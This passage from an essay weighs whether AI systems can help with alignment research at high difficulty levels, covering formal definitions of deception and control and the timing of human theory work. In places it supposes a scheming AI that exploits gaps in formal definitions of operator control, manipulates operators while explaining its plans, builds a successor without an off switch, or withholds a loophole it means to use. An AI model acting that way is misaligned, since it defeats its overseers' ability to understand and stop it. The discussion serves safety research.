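| Operators can stop the agent's effects whenever they would want to, if they understood them | Exploit whatever the formal definitions of "want" and "understood" leave out |

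The last definition is closest to what people care about but the hardest to state formally. An agent that explains its plans always influences what its operators want, so the definition has to separate explanation from manipulation, and researchers would not learn where to draw that line by proving more theorems.

Mathematicians usually have an easier task. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns whole numbers, and nobody disputes what those are. Mathematicians have used many of their other definitions for generations and replaced the bad ones. Alignment researchers have no similar history with definitions of deception or control. At level 8, they might not discover that a definition is bad until a dangerous system has exploited it.

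As with definitions of deception, AI systems could help by suggesting counterexamples, such as the successor without an off switch. But people would still have to decide when to stop looking for more, and a scheming system could withhold the loophole it intended to use.

Researchers might decide to trust an AI system with a good record, as scientists trust colleagues whose experiments they have no time to repeat. But scientists can expect someone to notice a serious mistake eventually, and at level 8 of alignment difficulty that might be too late.

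The evidence that AI systems can do this conceptual work is much thinner than the evidence from mathematics. Africa knew of no good benchmark for such work, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested did poorly on open-ended questions. Wentworth and Kosoy, who both work on alignment theory, have strong reservations about delegating alignment research but do not rule it out.

One hint that models can choose good questions comes from mathematics. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems its model had solved, because the problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed the problems itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, the model was choosing questions in fields that already had good definitions.

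### Whether human theorists should start now or wait

People draw two opposite lessons from this. One is that human theorists should switch to working on definitions now. If AI systems can supply proofs within hours, choosing what to prove becomes a much larger share of the remaining work, as in the earlier effort model. Good definitions may also take years to develop, because people have to use them, find their flaws and revise them. Under a sharp left turn, there would not be enough time for this after capable assistants arrived.

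The mathematicians' reaction to OpenAI's results gives another reason. Twenty-eight Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that AI companies could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the October manuscripts as AI slop. A colleague of Monash University professor Melissa Lee couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

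In pure mathematics, people can spend a decade working out what an unreadable proof means, but at level 8 they would need to understand a theory before building the system it describes. Martin hopes that theoretical insight will inspire new alignment techniques, but an unreadable proof might show that one design was safe without helping people much to find another if that design proved impractical.

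The opposite lesson is that theory should wait for better AI assistants. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem became almost nine times faster in about two months. If AI help with conceptual work improves even a fraction as quickly, a definition that takes a theorist three years today might soon take weeks. The assistants could also improve the work by letting a theorist propose a definition, see what follows from it, and abandon it the same day if it permits something absurd. Without this feedback, theorists may spend years on concepts that turn out to be useless, much as Anthropic warned when it argued for putting experiments first.

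Waiting for AI systems to do the work makes sense for proofs, since a theorist who spends 2027 proving a difficult lemma by hand may only save an AI system a few hours. Waiting is much riskier for definitions, because it depends on AI assistants becoming good at conceptual work before they become dangerous, and on people who have not done such work recognising good results. Starting early will have wasted some researchers' time if alignment turns out to be easier than level 8, but if it is level 8 or harder, waiting could leave researchers with thousands of checked theorems and no way to tell which of them matter.

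The two views are partly compatible, since theorists can use existing models to look for flaws in their definitions while they wait for better models. But they can't postpone learning to judge the models' answers.

### Levels 9 and 10

At level 9, people would need a replacement for deep learning. A delegate could help invent one, but it would itself be a deep learning system. People would have less reason to trust it the better it was at such research. Martin considers the hopes for a fundamentally safer paradigm "pretty thin". At level 10, a delegate would be most useful if it could convincingly demonstrate that alignment is impossible.

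The main decision at both levels is whether to build such systems at all. Martin argues that if alignment is very hard, thorough testing and interpretability work on the most advanced systems could reveal this and help motivate people to stop. AI delegates could do much of that work, and people could check the failures these delegates reported. But people would still have to act on the results, and a lab that had planned to have AI solve alignment might treat each failure as a reason to build a better delegate.
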